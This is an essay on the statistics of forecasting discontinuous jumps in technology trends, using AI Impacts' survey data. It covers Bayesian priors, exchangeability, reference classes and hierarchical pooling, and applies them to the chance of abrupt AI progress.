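If the period starts at the first known event, that event was certain to be in the sample and carries no information about the rate, so the exponent becomes −S. The earthquake example has a fixed period with S = 0 and t = T, so the formula gives 50%, the same result as dividing time into ever shorter intervals.

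The choice of prior matters less as events accumulate. For example, using only Chile's three most recent earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, Sevilla and Erdil's 1/λ prior gives a 38% chance that no more occur before 2030, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%. With the 14 most recent, which go back to 1906, the 1/λ prior gives 44% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 40%.

### Thirty-four years of computer chess

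AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump as large as ten years of progress in the best computer chess rating from 1984 to 2018. It uses ratings from a Swedish association that plays programs against one another on standard hardware. A four-year jump in 2008 came partly from faster computers, which the association introduced at the same time as a stronger program.

With no jumps in 34 years, the time-invariant rule gives a 23% chance of one in the next decade, calculated as 1 − (1 + 10/34)^(−1). The survey's average of 0.1% a year gives a 1% chance.

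Part of this gap arises because the chess figure covers any jump of at least ten years, while the 0.1% covers only large, robust ones. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of the first kind and 14 of the second. If both kinds were spread over the trends and years in the same way, the yearly rate for jumps of at least ten years would be about 0.63%, and the chance per decade about 6%. The remaining difference, a factor of nearly four, comes from the prior.

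The time-invariant rule in effect adds one imaginary jump that took no time to occur. The 34 quiet years then count as one jump in 34 years, or 2.9% a year, although nobody has observed any jump. The record can exclude only very high rates. The chance of 34 quiet years would be about 5% at a rate of 9% a year, 71% at 1%, and 97% at 0.1%. Kipping (2021), in *Black Swans in Astronomical Data*, uses the same reasoning for astronomical anomalies seen only once: a quiet spell is improbable only if it is much longer than the average wait.

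The chess record therefore does little to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. Martin and colleagues describe the general principle that if two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, observing it doesn't change their relative probabilities. The philosopher Karl Popper considered this principle a serious objection to Bayesian reasoning.

A forecaster who takes the other trends into account could begin with a Gamma prior of shape 0.5 and rate 500, which has a mean of 0.1% a year and carries as much weight as observing half a jump in 500 years. After the 34 years of chess data, which contain no large, robust jump, the rate parameter is 534 and the mean is 0.094%. The chance of such a jump in the next decade falls only from 0.99% to 0.92%. Halving the mean rate would take 500 years without a jump, whereas a single large, robust jump during the 34 years would have nearly tripled it.

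The same prior would barely change the estimate for the survey as a whole. Adding its half a jump and 500 years to the 11 jumps and 8,360 years since 1800 leaves the rate at 0.13% a year.

To compare like with like, the forecaster can keep the shape at 0.5 and raise the mean to 0.63%, the rough rate for jumps of at least ten years. The chance of such a jump in the next decade is then 5.8% before updating on the chess record and 4.1% after.

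Another possibility is that the event can never happen. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave this hypothesis half of the prior probability and spread the rest uniformly. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that after n trials without the event, its chance on the next trial is then 1/(n + 2)², compared with 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule. After 34 yearly trials without a jump, the chance of one in the next decade is only 0.6%. But Haldane's rule is very sensitive to the time unit, and with monthly trials the chance drops to 0.06%.

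| Prior | Size of jump | Chance per decade before the chess record | Chance in the next decade after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-invariant rule | At least ten years | Undefined | 23% |
| Gamma, mean 0.63% a year | At least ten years | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Haldane's rule, yearly trials | At least ten years | 45% | 0.6% |
| Gamma, mean 0.1% a year | Large and robust | 0.99% | 0.92% |

The first three rows give forecasts of the same event from the same record, but the highest is almost 40 times the lowest. A few more years of data would not resolve this difference. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) continues the ratings to 2023. If those years also lack a ten-year jump, the 23% forecast falls only to 20%.

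Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule performs badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. They recommend using background information, when it is available, to choose a better prior. The other trends provide such information for chess, so the 4.1% estimate is more sensible than the 23% estimate. How much weight to give the other trends depends on how similar they are to chess.

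### Events that are not independent

The intervals above also assume that the trends and events are independent. Four of the ten events come from the three trends in transatlantic speed: the two telegraphs, the first non-stop flight and the first intercontinental ballistic missile. The two telegraphs were arguably one project, because the businessman Cyrus West Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable between 1857 and 1866. The 1858 cable worked for only about a month, and the 1866 cable was the next to succeed.

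The SS Great Eastern, also one of the ten events, laid that second cable. Grace doubts that either jump caused the other, partly because other ships had laid the first cable. But a common cause is possible, and Grace suggests that the time and place may have been unusually favourable to "solitary technological dreamers" with ambitious projects.

Related cases carry less information than their number implies. The Pyramid of Djoser produced a jump in three series of structure heights, but the second and third series reveal almost nothing more about how often technologies jump. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. If n cases fall into groups of m, and the correlation between cases in the same group is ρ, then

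effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The survey's 38 trends cover about 21 areas, an average of 1.8 per area. If trends in the same area always jumped together, ρ would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 21. If ρ were 0.5, it would be about 27. These are approximations, because some areas have several trends and others only one.

With 21 independent trends and the same 32% share, the 95% interval widens from 19%–48% to 16%–53%. The change is modest because interval width depends on the square root of the sample size. Small samples of related cases still need care, because in simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bell-curve intervals remained unreliable for small samples even after the standard adjustment for grouped questions.

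The adjustment changes only the confidence in the 32% share, whereas counting areas instead of trends also changes the share itself. Nine of the 21 areas (43%, with an interval from 24% to 64%) had at least one large, robust jump. This share is higher because an area with several trends has several chances to jump. The 43% figure is better for estimating whether any metric in a field will jump, but it is too high for a particular metric.

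Dependence has a similar effect on the count of events. If the four transatlantic events count as one, there are seven independent cases. The interval for a count of seven is 2.8 to 14.4, so its upper end is about five times its lower end, compared with just under four times for a count of ten.

### Sampling error against the other errors

The historical measurements are imperfect, but sampling error would remain even if they were perfect. Grace's margin of three events for corrections to the list suggests a range of seven to 13, well inside the range of 4.8 to 18.4 from sampling error. If the three-event margin is treated as a 95% interval, its standard deviation is about 1.5 events, compared with 3.2 for sampling error. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is 3.5, about a tenth more than from sampling error alone.

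Some of the ten events qualify as large jumps more clearly than others. The George Washington Bridge and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, with jumps of 132 and 140 years, are close enough to the 100-year threshold that a somewhat steeper past trend would remove them. The Pyramid of Djoser would survive a larger error. Grace is unsure of the height of the previous record holder, the Anu Ziggurat, which is listed at 13 metres but supported a temple that looks about equally tall. Doubling the ziggurat's height would reduce Djoser's jump from roughly 9,000 years to about 1,800, still well above the threshold.

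Mistakes about events matter more for the share of trends, because some events account for several trends. Removing Djoser and the Great Eastern would eliminate two of the ten events but five of the 12 trends. The share would drop from 32% to 18%, slightly below the interval from sampling error.

The Great Eastern could plausibly be removed, because its jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13 if the trend was a hyperbola. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* shows that, in the warship data, 1 divided by the cube of tonnage falls in a roughly straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted size becomes infinite. The Great Eastern was launched in 1858, so its tonnage could be at most 11 years ahead of that curve, however large the ship was.

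The hyperbola fits the warships' past, but its forecast failed badly because nobody built a longer ship than the Great Eastern until 1899. The exponential trend is therefore still defensible. Choosing the hyperbola would shrink the jump by more than 95%, but would lower the count only from ten events to nine and the share of trends from 32% to 26%. Smaller jumps are more sensitive to this choice, which removes every jump of ten years or more from the warship series, where the exponential or linear trends gave eleven in tonnage and six in displacement.

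Other trends could have the same problem, because AI Impacts generally did not look for curves that fit better than a straight line or an exponential. Sempere found a similar sensitivity in the time needed to travel around the world. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the first aeroplane record (1931) is 11 years ahead of the trend if progress is measured in days saved, and 40.5 years ahead if it is measured in proportional reductions. Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit is one year ahead by the first measure and 27.5 years ahead by the second. A trend in days saved would eventually predict negative travel times, so proportional reduction is the more credible measure here.

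The judgement of robustness has a greater effect on the count. Without it, AI Impacts would count 29 events that caused large jumps instead of ten, which is well outside the interval from sampling error. The share of trends with a large jump changes much less, from 12 in 38 to 15 in 38, because most of the additional jumps occurred in trends that already had a robust one.

The two data sets differ by even more. AI Impacts' share is 32%, four times Sempere's 8%. Their 95% intervals, 19% to 48% and 3% to 19%, barely meet, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The bias in how AI Impacts selected its trends is a more likely explanation.

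Sempere's interval is slightly too narrow, because *A prior for technological discontinuities* gets its four jumps in 50 by assuming that a third of the 12 apparent big jumps were large and robust. The only check on that third comes from the cases both projects covered, where the proportion was three in eight. With a uniform prior, that gives an interval from 14% to 70%. Including this uncertainty and the uncertainty about the 12 in 50 does not close the gap between the data sets. It gives a mean of about 10% and a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for a simple count of four in 50.

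| Source of error | Effect on the 32% share of trends |
|---|---|
| Sampling error, 38 independent trends | 19% to 48% |
| Sampling error, 21 effective trends | 16% to 53% |
| Great Eastern measured against a hyperbola | Falls to 26% |
| Great Eastern and Djoser both removed | Falls to 18% |
| Non-robust large jumps included | Rises to 39% |
| Sempere's sample used instead | Falls to 8% |

The choice of sample is therefore the largest source of error in the estimated share of trends with jumps, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Suppose AI Impacts studied ten times as many trends, chosen in the same way, and found large, robust jumps in 120 of 380. The 95% interval would narrow to 27%–36%. If the true share for ordinary technologies were 8%, the larger study's estimate would be just as far from it, despite the much narrower interval.

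## Testing whether the trends are alike enough to pool

The Beta and Poisson calculations give every trend the same unknown chance of a jump, so the history of bridges counts as much as the history of chess programs in a forecast about AI. Statisticians call this complete pooling. It makes the most of a small sample, but it misleads if some kinds of trend jump much more often than others, or if AI differs from all of them.

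### Exchangeability

Pooling depends on the forecaster judging that the trends are exchangeable, which means that relabelling them would not change the probabilities the forecaster assigns. If the histories of 38 trends were sealed in unmarked envelopes, one to each, a forecaster would have no reason to think that envelope 7 was more likely to contain a jump than envelope 30, or that jumps in both envelopes 1 and 2 were more likely than jumps in both envelopes 8 and 19. In symbols, if xi is 1 when trend i jumped and 0 when it did not, the trends are exchangeable if P(x1, x2, …, xn) keeps the same value however the forecaster reorders the x's.

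Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, emphasise that exchangeability expresses what a forecaster knows and is not a physical property of the cases. Their example is an urn with an unknown share of white balls, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. A forecaster who sees no information in the order of the draws will reason as if somebody had first picked the share of white balls at random, even though nobody did.

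The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that this always holds. If an endless sequence of yes-or-no cases is exchangeable, the probability of any particular record with S jumps in n trends is

∫ p^S × (1 − p)^(n − S) × π(p) dp

Here p is the share of trends that would jump in the long run, and π(p) is the forecaster's prior for it. Exchangeable cases can be treated as independent draws with one unknown rate, p. The forecaster can learn about the 39th trend from the first 38 only because p is unknown.

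The theorem requires a sequence that could go on indefinitely. Suppose an urn holds one white and one black ball, and someone draws both without putting the first back. The two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But drawing white first guarantees black second, which couldn't happen if the draws were independent and each had the same fixed chance of being white. Technology has so many possible trends that the requirement hardly matters for a sample of 38.

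Exchangeable cases need not be similar. *Hierarchical models*, a set of lecture notes on the University of Helsinki's wiki, gives the example of measurements of animals from different farms. If nobody knows which animal came from which farm, the measurements are exchangeable, however much the farms differ. The notes quote a textbook by Gelman and colleagues, who write that in practice "ignorance implies exchangeability" and add that this is no reason to stay ignorant. A forecaster who knows that one trend measures bridge spans and another measures deaths from syphilis needs a better reason than ignorance to treat them alike.

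The order of the cases may also matter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that reasonable probabilities are ever exactly exchangeable, meaning unaffected by order. If a sequence has alternated between heads and tails, another head may be more likely than after a jumbled sequence with the same number of heads, because the alternation may come from a rule. Dates could matter similarly for technology. Eight of the ten events that caused large, robust jumps happened between 1858 and 1957, and only one has happened since. A forecaster who believes that jumps are becoming rarer would not ignore that order.

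### Trends that are alike only within groups

De Finetti considered full exchangeability a limiting case, in which the analogy between cases is absolute. Rebaudo, Lin and Müller (2021), in *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, quote his 1938 proposal to relax it. Under partial exchangeability, a forecaster can swap cases within a group without changing any probability, but swapping cases between groups may change the probabilities. For example, animals from the same farm are interchangeable, but animals from different farms may not be. *The role of exchangeability in causal inference* (2020) describes the same idea as comparability within subpopulations, which a recorded characteristic can define. For technology trends, that characteristic might be the kind of metric.

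De Finetti's theorem extends to this case by giving each group its own unknown rate. The forecaster's prior must then cover all the rates together, including how closely they are related. At one extreme, the rates are identical and the groups can be pooled completely. At the other, the rates are unrelated, and observing a thousand animals on farm A doesn't help predict the rate on farm B. Rebaudo and colleagues call both extremes degenerate. Between these extremes, each case is informative about every group, but most informative about its own.

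Some technology data belong to more than one group. For example, the 1919 flight across the Atlantic set records for both passengers and military payloads. Rebaudo and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the same patients appear in the records of several hospitals and treating them as different people would discard information.

A forecaster who pools the past trends to predict AI judges that those trends are alike and that the AI trend is like them. Neither judgement implies the other. The animals on ten farms might all be nearly identical, yet differ from those on an eleventh farm in another country. Or the ten farms might vary enormously, but their average would still be a fair forecast for an eleventh farm picked at random from the same region. Counts of past jumps can test only the first judgement. The second has to be argued from what AI and the other technologies have in common.

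### Counting the trends that never jumped

A forecaster can check by hand whether the 38 trends share one rate of jumps. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, an average of 2.3 per trend. If every trend had that rate, the Poisson formula would give each a chance of e^(−2.3), or about 10%, of having no jump, so about four of the 38 should have none. But 18 have none, and the chance of at least that many under a shared rate is less than one in a hundred million.

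The same check gives very different results for other definitions of a jump. Each row of the table below compares the numbers of trends in the survey with the numbers that a single shared rate predicts.

| Jumps counted | Total | Predicted with none, one, two or more | Observed with none, one, two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten years | 88 | 3.8, 8.7, 25.6 | 18, 6, 14 |
| Large | 39 | 13.6, 14.0, 10.4 | 23, 5, 10 |
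| Robust, of either size | 20 | 22.4, 11.8, 3.7 | 22, 12, 4 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 26.3, 9.7, 2.0 | 26, 10, 2 |

Statisticians often summarise such a check with the ratio of the variance to the mean, which should be close to 1 for counts with a shared Poisson rate. The ratio is 0.94 for the large, robust jumps and at least 3.3 for all 88 jumps, even if the jumps in the 14 trends with two or more were split as evenly as possible among those trends.

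The jumps were not spread evenly across the trends. Two series of warship sizes account for 17 of the 88 jumps, and four series of structure heights had between five and eight each, so these six trends account for at least 37. Some of this clustering may come from the choice of curve, because a series that keeps accelerating, as the warships did, will keep exceeding an exponential. Very unequal jump rates can therefore reflect how well the assumed curve fitted each series, as well as real differences between technologies.

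A simple tally of which trends jumped would have missed these differences. Suppose each trend is equally likely to be of a type with a 60% chance of jumping or a type with a 4% chance, and nobody knows which is which. The number of trends that jump then has the same distribution as if every trend had a 32% chance. The check can detect unequal rates only because some trends jumped more than once.

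### Why the close match proves little

The agreement for large, robust jumps is almost exact, but 14 jumps are too few for a demanding test. Scattering 14 jumps at random over 38 trends leaves an average of 26 trends without one. If only 19 of the trends could jump, the average would be 28. In either case, the count typically varies by one or two by chance. The observed record is only about three times as likely if all 38 trends share a rate as it is if an unknown half of them can never jump.

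The trends also cover periods of unequal length. At 0.1% a year, the 34 years of chess ratings should contain 0.03 large, robust jumps on average, while the 12,000 years of structure heights should contain 12. A shared yearly rate would produce much more uneven counts than the survey found. Any support the close match gives to a common rate per trend is therefore equally strong evidence against a common rate per year. Poor early records may also explain why the longest series do not have more jumps.

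Some trends are linked, so one event can be counted several times. A forecaster can reduce this duplication by counting each event once in each of the 21 areas. Twelve areas then have no large, robust jump, seven have one and two have two. If all areas shared one rate, the expected numbers would be 12.4, 6.5 and 2.0. The observed numbers still match the expected ones, but they are now based on only 11 jumps.

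Judging which jumps were robust may have helped produce the match. Soon after Djoser, the Egyptians built the Meidum Pyramid, another large jump. Grace did not count it as robust because it was unclear how the trend should continue after Djoser. One robust jump can therefore keep the next from qualifying, which spreads the counted jumps more evenly across trends. If Meidum had counted in the three series where Djoser did, 26 trends would have had no robust jumps, 7 would have had one, and 5 would have had two or more. A shared rate would have predicted about 24, 11 and 3.

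Unequal rates alone would not change the forecast for a new trend if the forecaster knows nothing else about it. If half of all trends can never jump and the rest have a 64% chance, a trend picked at random still has a 32% chance. The difference matters once the forecaster can tell which half the new trend probably belongs to.

### Jumps by kind of metric

AI Impacts classified each metric in two ways. One classification describes what is measured:

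- Technical metrics are basic physical parameters, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator.
- Product metrics describe usable goods or services, such as the size of the largest ships.
- Industry metrics cover a whole industry, such as the total production of books.
- Societal metrics cover society at large, such as deaths from syphilis.

The other classification sorts metrics by how close they come to what people want. A feature is desirable but far from the whole purpose, like the size of a ship. A performance measure approximates the purpose, like the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. A value measure approximates the overall worth of the effort, like the real price of books.

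Most of the trends fall into three combinations of these categories. The table counts all large jumps, robust or not, so the overall share is 15 in 38, or 39%, instead of the 32% for large, robust ones. The last two columns use a uniform prior.

| Kind of metric | Example | Trends | With a large jump | Laplace's rule | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Ship size | 16 | 11 | 67% | 44%–86% |
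| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 3 | 40% | 14%–70% |
| Product performance | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 0 | 12.5% | 0.4%–41% |
| All others | Total book production | 8 | 1 | 20% | 3%–48% |
| All trends | | 38 | 15 | 40% | 26%–55% |

Only one trend among the "others" had a large jump, and it must be total book production. Book production had five jumps of at least ten years, four of them large, and AI Impacts gives the same numbers for the whole group.

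One plausible reason that features jump more often than performance is that a builder can push one feature a long way by neglecting the rest. Brunel made a ship five times as heavy as any other, and it lost money. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words. Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable was a huge improvement for short messages but may have been no improvement for long ones. A measure closer to the overall purpose of a technology depends on many features, so a leap in one of them moves it less.

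AI metrics can fall into any of these groups. The number of parameters in a language model is a product feature, like the tonnage of a ship. A chess program's rating or the share of images that a system labels correctly is a performance measure. World output, which some forecasters use to define takeoff, is a societal measure and belongs with the "others". Most disputes about human-level AI concern what the systems can do, so the performance group is the closest match.

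Conditioning means estimating the rate only from trends that share a feature with the new one. For an AI performance measure, it lowers the estimated chance of a large jump from 40% to 12.5%. About four-fifths of the trends with a large jump had a robust one. If the same fraction held for performance measures, the chance of a large, robust jump would be about 10%. For a model's parameter count, conditioning would raise the estimated chance of a large jump to 67%, although both metrics may describe the same AI system.

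### The price of a closer comparison

Counting only similar trends removes the bias from unlike ones, but it leaves very few to count. The six trends in performance measures had no jumps, which would happen 5% of the time if the true rate were 39%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on their rate is therefore about 39%, almost exactly the share of trends with jumps in the whole survey. The six trends give reason to suspect a lower rate for performance measures, but they barely exclude the rate for the whole survey.

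The prior also supplies much of the 12.5%. The Jeffreys prior gives 7% for the same six trends.

Even the count of zero large jumps in performance measures depends on a judgement about one trend. Two improvements in cotton cleaning, in 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier data. AI Impacts thinks these could easily come from ignorance of early cotton gins, and did not include them in its count of large jumps. If either were genuine, one of the six performance trends would have a large jump. Laplace's rule would then give 25%, and the upper bound would rise to 58%.

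Using only the performance trends gives a better estimate when their true rate of jumps is far enough from the pooled rate. As a rough calculation, suppose the true rate for performance measures is 20%. The observed share in six such trends will typically miss it by about 16 percentage points. The share in all 38 trends varies less by chance, but it centres on about 39%, so its typical error is slightly larger, at 21 points. If the true rate is 30%, however, the typical error is 19 points with six trends and only 12 with all 38, so pooling is clearly better even though it centres on the wrong rate. Forecasters do not know the true rate, which is a good reason to prefer an estimate between the two shares.

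The difference between product features and the other trends looks stronger than the result for performance alone. Eleven of 16 product features had a large jump, compared with four of the other 22 trends. If the kind of metric made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of product features would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time.

Linked trends weaken this result too. All four series of structure heights had large jumps, as did both series of ship sizes. If all six count as product features, and the forecaster treats structure heights as one trend and ship sizes as another, the share of product-feature trends with large jumps falls from 11 in 16 to 7 in 12. Chance would then produce a gap as large as the remaining one about 2% of the time.

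These percentages would be convincing if someone had predicted the pattern before collecting the data. AI Impacts set out to learn whether any factors predict jumps, but its examples were whether progress was conceptual and whether the trend had jumped before. It reported the breakdown by kind of metric among its observations on the cases it had collected. Anyone can divide 38 trends in many ways, such as by century, by country or by whether they are military. Five unrelated divisions, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 23% chance of producing at least one.

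The kind of metric is still a better candidate than most, because there is a reason to expect the difference. A forecaster could test it by collecting 20 new performance measures without first checking whether they contain jumps. A true rate of 40% would produce about eight large jumps among them, and a rate of 12.5% would produce two or three.

### The reference class problem

The choice between all 38 trends and the six performance measures is an example of the old problem of choosing a reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. Any new case belongs to many such sets, which often have different rates.

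Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, illustrate the trade-off with a life insurer estimating the chance that a customer named Alice will die within a year. No past customer is identical to Alice in every way, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and its estimate depends on which differences it allows.

They also use a rodeo puzzle, which Cohen introduced in 1977 and Bolinger later adapted. Of 1,000 people at the rodeo, only ten paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian and a former boy scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if the reference class is everyone at the rodeo, 10% if it is the scouts, and 33% if it is the Canadians. There are no separate figures for Canadian scouts because Alfred is the only one.

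The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule would favour scouts or Canadians over the whole crowd, but it does not help to choose between them, because neither contains the other. It also leaves open how many cases make statistics reliable. For AI, the narrowest class in the survey is the two AI trends, and the next might be the six performance measures. A forecaster who considered six too few would go back to all 38.

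Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, asked for a class so uniform that no further division would change the probability. Roth and Tolbert point out that no finite amount of data can confirm that a class meets this standard. The 38 trends do not meet it if the difference between features and performance is real, and someone might find a similar division within the 16 product features.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the reference class problem arise for all the main interpretations of probability, not only for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies in a class of cases. Part of Hájek's solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance of a jump given that a trend measures performance can then differ from the chance given that it measures AI, without contradiction. But Hájek accepts that a practical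 problem remains, because someone who has to act still needs to know which of these probabilities to use.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the difficulty shrinks when someone makes many predictions. If two models give very different answers for a large number of people, those people form a reference class. The forecaster can use their actual outcomes to find which model is wrong, as at least one must be, and correct it. This would work for technology trends in general, as with the 20 new performance measures, but it would not settle the question for the arrival of human-level AI, which will happen at most once.

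*Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter from a forecasting course, shows how an unlucky or biased choice of reference class can decide the answer. It describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 US election after placing him in a class of candidates who were good with the media but "could never be president". No member of that class had ever won, because its definition excluded winners. A forecaster would make the same mistake by comparing AI with technologies "that took the world by surprise".

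The chapter recommends using the simplest available classes, or averaging over many. Its example is a November 2021 estimate of the chance that Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Past presidential terms gave 84%, or 92% after excluding presidents who left office before the point Biden had reached in his term. Mortality tables for a man of his age gave 85%, close enough to the other estimates that the choice of class hardly matters.

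The reference classes for AI agree much less. For a large jump, Laplace's rule gives 40% from all 38 trends, 12.5% from the performance measures and 25% from the two AI trends, for an average of 26%. Averaging prevents any one class from dominating, but it gives the two AI trends as much weight as all 38.

### Whether AI belongs among the suspected jumpers

Another possible reference class is technologies that people singled out as likely to jump. The survey's selection bias makes 32% too high for an ordinary trend, but many people have proposed AI as a candidate for abrupt progress. If both AI and the 38 trends attracted attention because they looked likely to jump, the biased sample may be the fairer comparison, and lowering the 32% to Sempere's 8% would be a mistake.

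This argument is somewhat persuasive. A doctor estimating the chance that a new patient's chest pain means a heart attack should use data from patients who came to hospital with chest pain, even though they are a very biased sample of the population, because the new patient came to hospital in the same way.

However, AI entered the survey's sample differently from most of the other cases. People generally suggested past technologies after seeing how they turned out, but nobody can yet see a graph of AI reaching human level. Those who expect a jump from AI rely on theories about intelligence, feedback loops or missing insights. Recognising a jump on a graph is much easier than predicting one, so a sample chosen in hindsight should contain more real jumps than a list of predictions.

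Suppose that 8% of ordinary trends have a large, robust jump and that selection raised the share in the sample to 32%. The odds of a jump would have risen from 8:92 to 32:68, so trends that jumped would have been 5.4 times as likely to enter the sample as those that did not. Applying the 32% to AI assumes that people are also 5.4 times as likely to suspect a jump in advance when a trend will have one as when it will not. If they were only twice as likely, their suspicion would raise the 8% to about 15%.

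There is little evidence of how well such suspicions distinguish technologies that jump from those that don't. Testing them would require a list of technologies that people expected to jump, made before anyone knew the outcome. People may also have singled out AI because a jump would have such large consequences, and they could discuss the possibility at length for the same reason even if it were unlikely.

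Another difference is that the researchers could look for a metric on which past technologies had progressed abruptly, whereas someone forecasting AI has to name the metric in advance. AI Impacts found a jump of more than a thousand years in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic, but no jump of even ten years in three measures of telecommunications capacity, including total bandwidth across the same ocean. Someone in 1850 who correctly predicted a revolution in communication could easily have chosen a metric that never jumped.

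The two AI trends in the survey, computer chess and image recognition, are the closest available test of the argument. They went through the same selection as the other trends, and neither jumped. The chance that two trends would both lack a large, robust jump is 46% at a rate of 32% and 85% at a rate of 8%, so this evidence favours the lower rate by less than two to one. Both AI trends also count as performance measures, so the evidence overlaps with that from the six performance measures. A forecaster who has already lowered the estimate because none of the six had a large jump should not lower it again for chess and image recognition.

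## Pooling in part with a hierarchical model

Six performance measures are too few to give a reliable rate alone, and the other 32 trends may be too different to count equally with them. Partial pooling, also called shrinkage, uses both groups. It pulls each group's share of jumps toward the overall average, and pulls more strongly when the group is small.

The documentation for Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, includes a classic example from baseball. Early in the 1970 season, 18 players had each batted 45 times. Roberto Clemente had the highest success rate, getting a hit 40% of the time, and Max Alvis had the lowest, at 16%. The group average was 27%. Partial pooling gives estimates of 32% for Clemente and 22% for Alvis. Over the rest of the season, Clemente got a hit 35% of the time and Alvis 20%, so for both players the pooled estimate was closer than either the player's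 early record or the group average.

The pull toward the average should be stronger when the groups' true rates differ less. The average would be the best estimate for every batter if all were equally skilled, but if their skills varied enormously, it would be better to rely on each player's own record. A hierarchical model estimates this variation along with the rates.

### The model and its shrinkage formula

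For technology trends, the model has three layers. In the bottom layer, each kind of metric has its own probability p that a trend contains a large jump. The model treats the n trends of each kind as independent, so the number that contain a large jump, S, follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and p.

In the middle layer, the jump probabilities for the different kinds of metric come from a common Beta distribution. Its mean, m, is the average rate across kinds, and its concentration, k, controls how closely the rates cluster around m. In the notation used earlier, this is Beta(km, k(1 − m)), and the standard deviation of the rates is the square root of m(1 − m)/(k + 1). When k is large, all kinds of metric jump about equally often.

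At the top level of the model, m and k are also unknown, so the forecaster estimates them from all the groups together. A jump in one kind of metric can therefore affect the forecast for another. *Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Binary Responses* (Brock, 2023) describes a medical version for several subtypes of one disease, in which a good response to a treatment in one subtype raises the expected response in the others.

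Given m and k, the usual Beta update turns the distribution for that kind into Beta(km + S, k(1 − m) + n − S). Its mean is the shrinkage estimate:

estimated rate = (k × m + S) / (k + n)

The other groups therefore count as k imaginary trends, of which a share m jumped. The estimate is a weighted average of the group's own share, S/n, with weight n/(k + n), and the overall mean, m, with weight k/(k + n). With k = 3, the group's own share gets a weight of 67% in a group of six trends and 84% in a group of 16.

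Complete pooling and full separation are the two extremes of this formula. Every group's estimate approaches m as k grows without limit, because the imaginary trends far outnumber the real ones, and approaches the group's own S/n as k falls to zero and the imaginary trends disappear.

### Estimates for four kinds of metric

Large jumps occurred in 11 of the survey's 16 trends in product features, 3 of 8 in technical features, 0 of 6 in product performance and 1 of 8 in the rest. A simple estimate of m is the overall share, 15 of 38, or 0.39.

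We can roughly estimate k by comparing the variance of the four shares with the variance expected from chance alone. The four shares have a variance of 0.092. If every kind had the same true rate, groups of these sizes would produce a variance of about 0.029. The difference, 0.063, is an estimate of the real variance between kinds. Setting it equal to m(1 − m)/(k + 1) gives a k of about 2.8, or roughly 3.

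| Kind of metric | Own share | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 69% | 67% | 64% | 57% | 39% |
| Technical feature | 38% | 38% | 38% | 39% | 39% |
| Product performance | 0% | 6% | 13% | 25% | 39% |
| All others | 13% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 39% |

The estimate for product features hardly depends on k, because 16 trends outweigh a few imaginary ones. But the estimate for performance measures, the closest match to most AI metrics, quadruples as k goes from 1 to 10.

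With k = 3, the estimate for performance measures is almost the same as the 12.5% from Laplace's rule, but this is a coincidence. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary jump in two trends, whatever the technology, while the hierarchical model adds about 1.2 jumps in three, based on the rest of the survey. The uncertainty is also about the same. Even with m and k fixed, the 95% interval for performance measures runs from 1% to 40%.

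Linked trends affect k as well as the shares. If structure heights again count as one trend and ship sizes as another, there are 7 large jumps in 12 product features. The four kinds then look more alike, and the estimate of k rises to 4.4. The rate for product features falls from 64% to 51%. The rate for performance measures barely changes, at 14%, because it is pulled more strongly toward the average but the average is lower.

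AI Impacts formed the fourth group from several categories that had too few trends to form their own groups. It mixes measures of whole industries with measures of whole societies, so there is little reason to expect one shared rate. A forecaster interested in world output could use the group's 20% rate, but could equally well treat world output as a new kind of metric.

### Why four groups barely determine the concentration

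The survey's sample size for estimating k is closer to four than to 38, because k describes how the kinds differ and there are only four kinds. A moment calculation that weights the kinds by their size gives a k of 1.6 instead of 2.8.

The likelihood of each k is the probability of the observed counts given that k, averaged over all values of m. It is highest when k is about 3, but is still about 60% of its maximum at k = 1 and about half at k = 10. Complete pooling makes the counts about 23 times less probable than the best k does. The four kinds therefore probably differ, but the counts give little idea of how much.

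More data of the same kind would help only slowly. In the Stan documentation's baseball example, k is poorly determined even with 18 players and 45 attempts each, with an 80% interval from roughly 25 to 225. At the low end, a player's own record gets about twice as much weight as the group, while at the high end the group gets about five times as much weight as the player's record. The shape of the common distribution matters too. The players' estimates range from 22% to 32% with the Beta distribution, but only from 24% to 29% when the documentation instead uses a bell curve on the log odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

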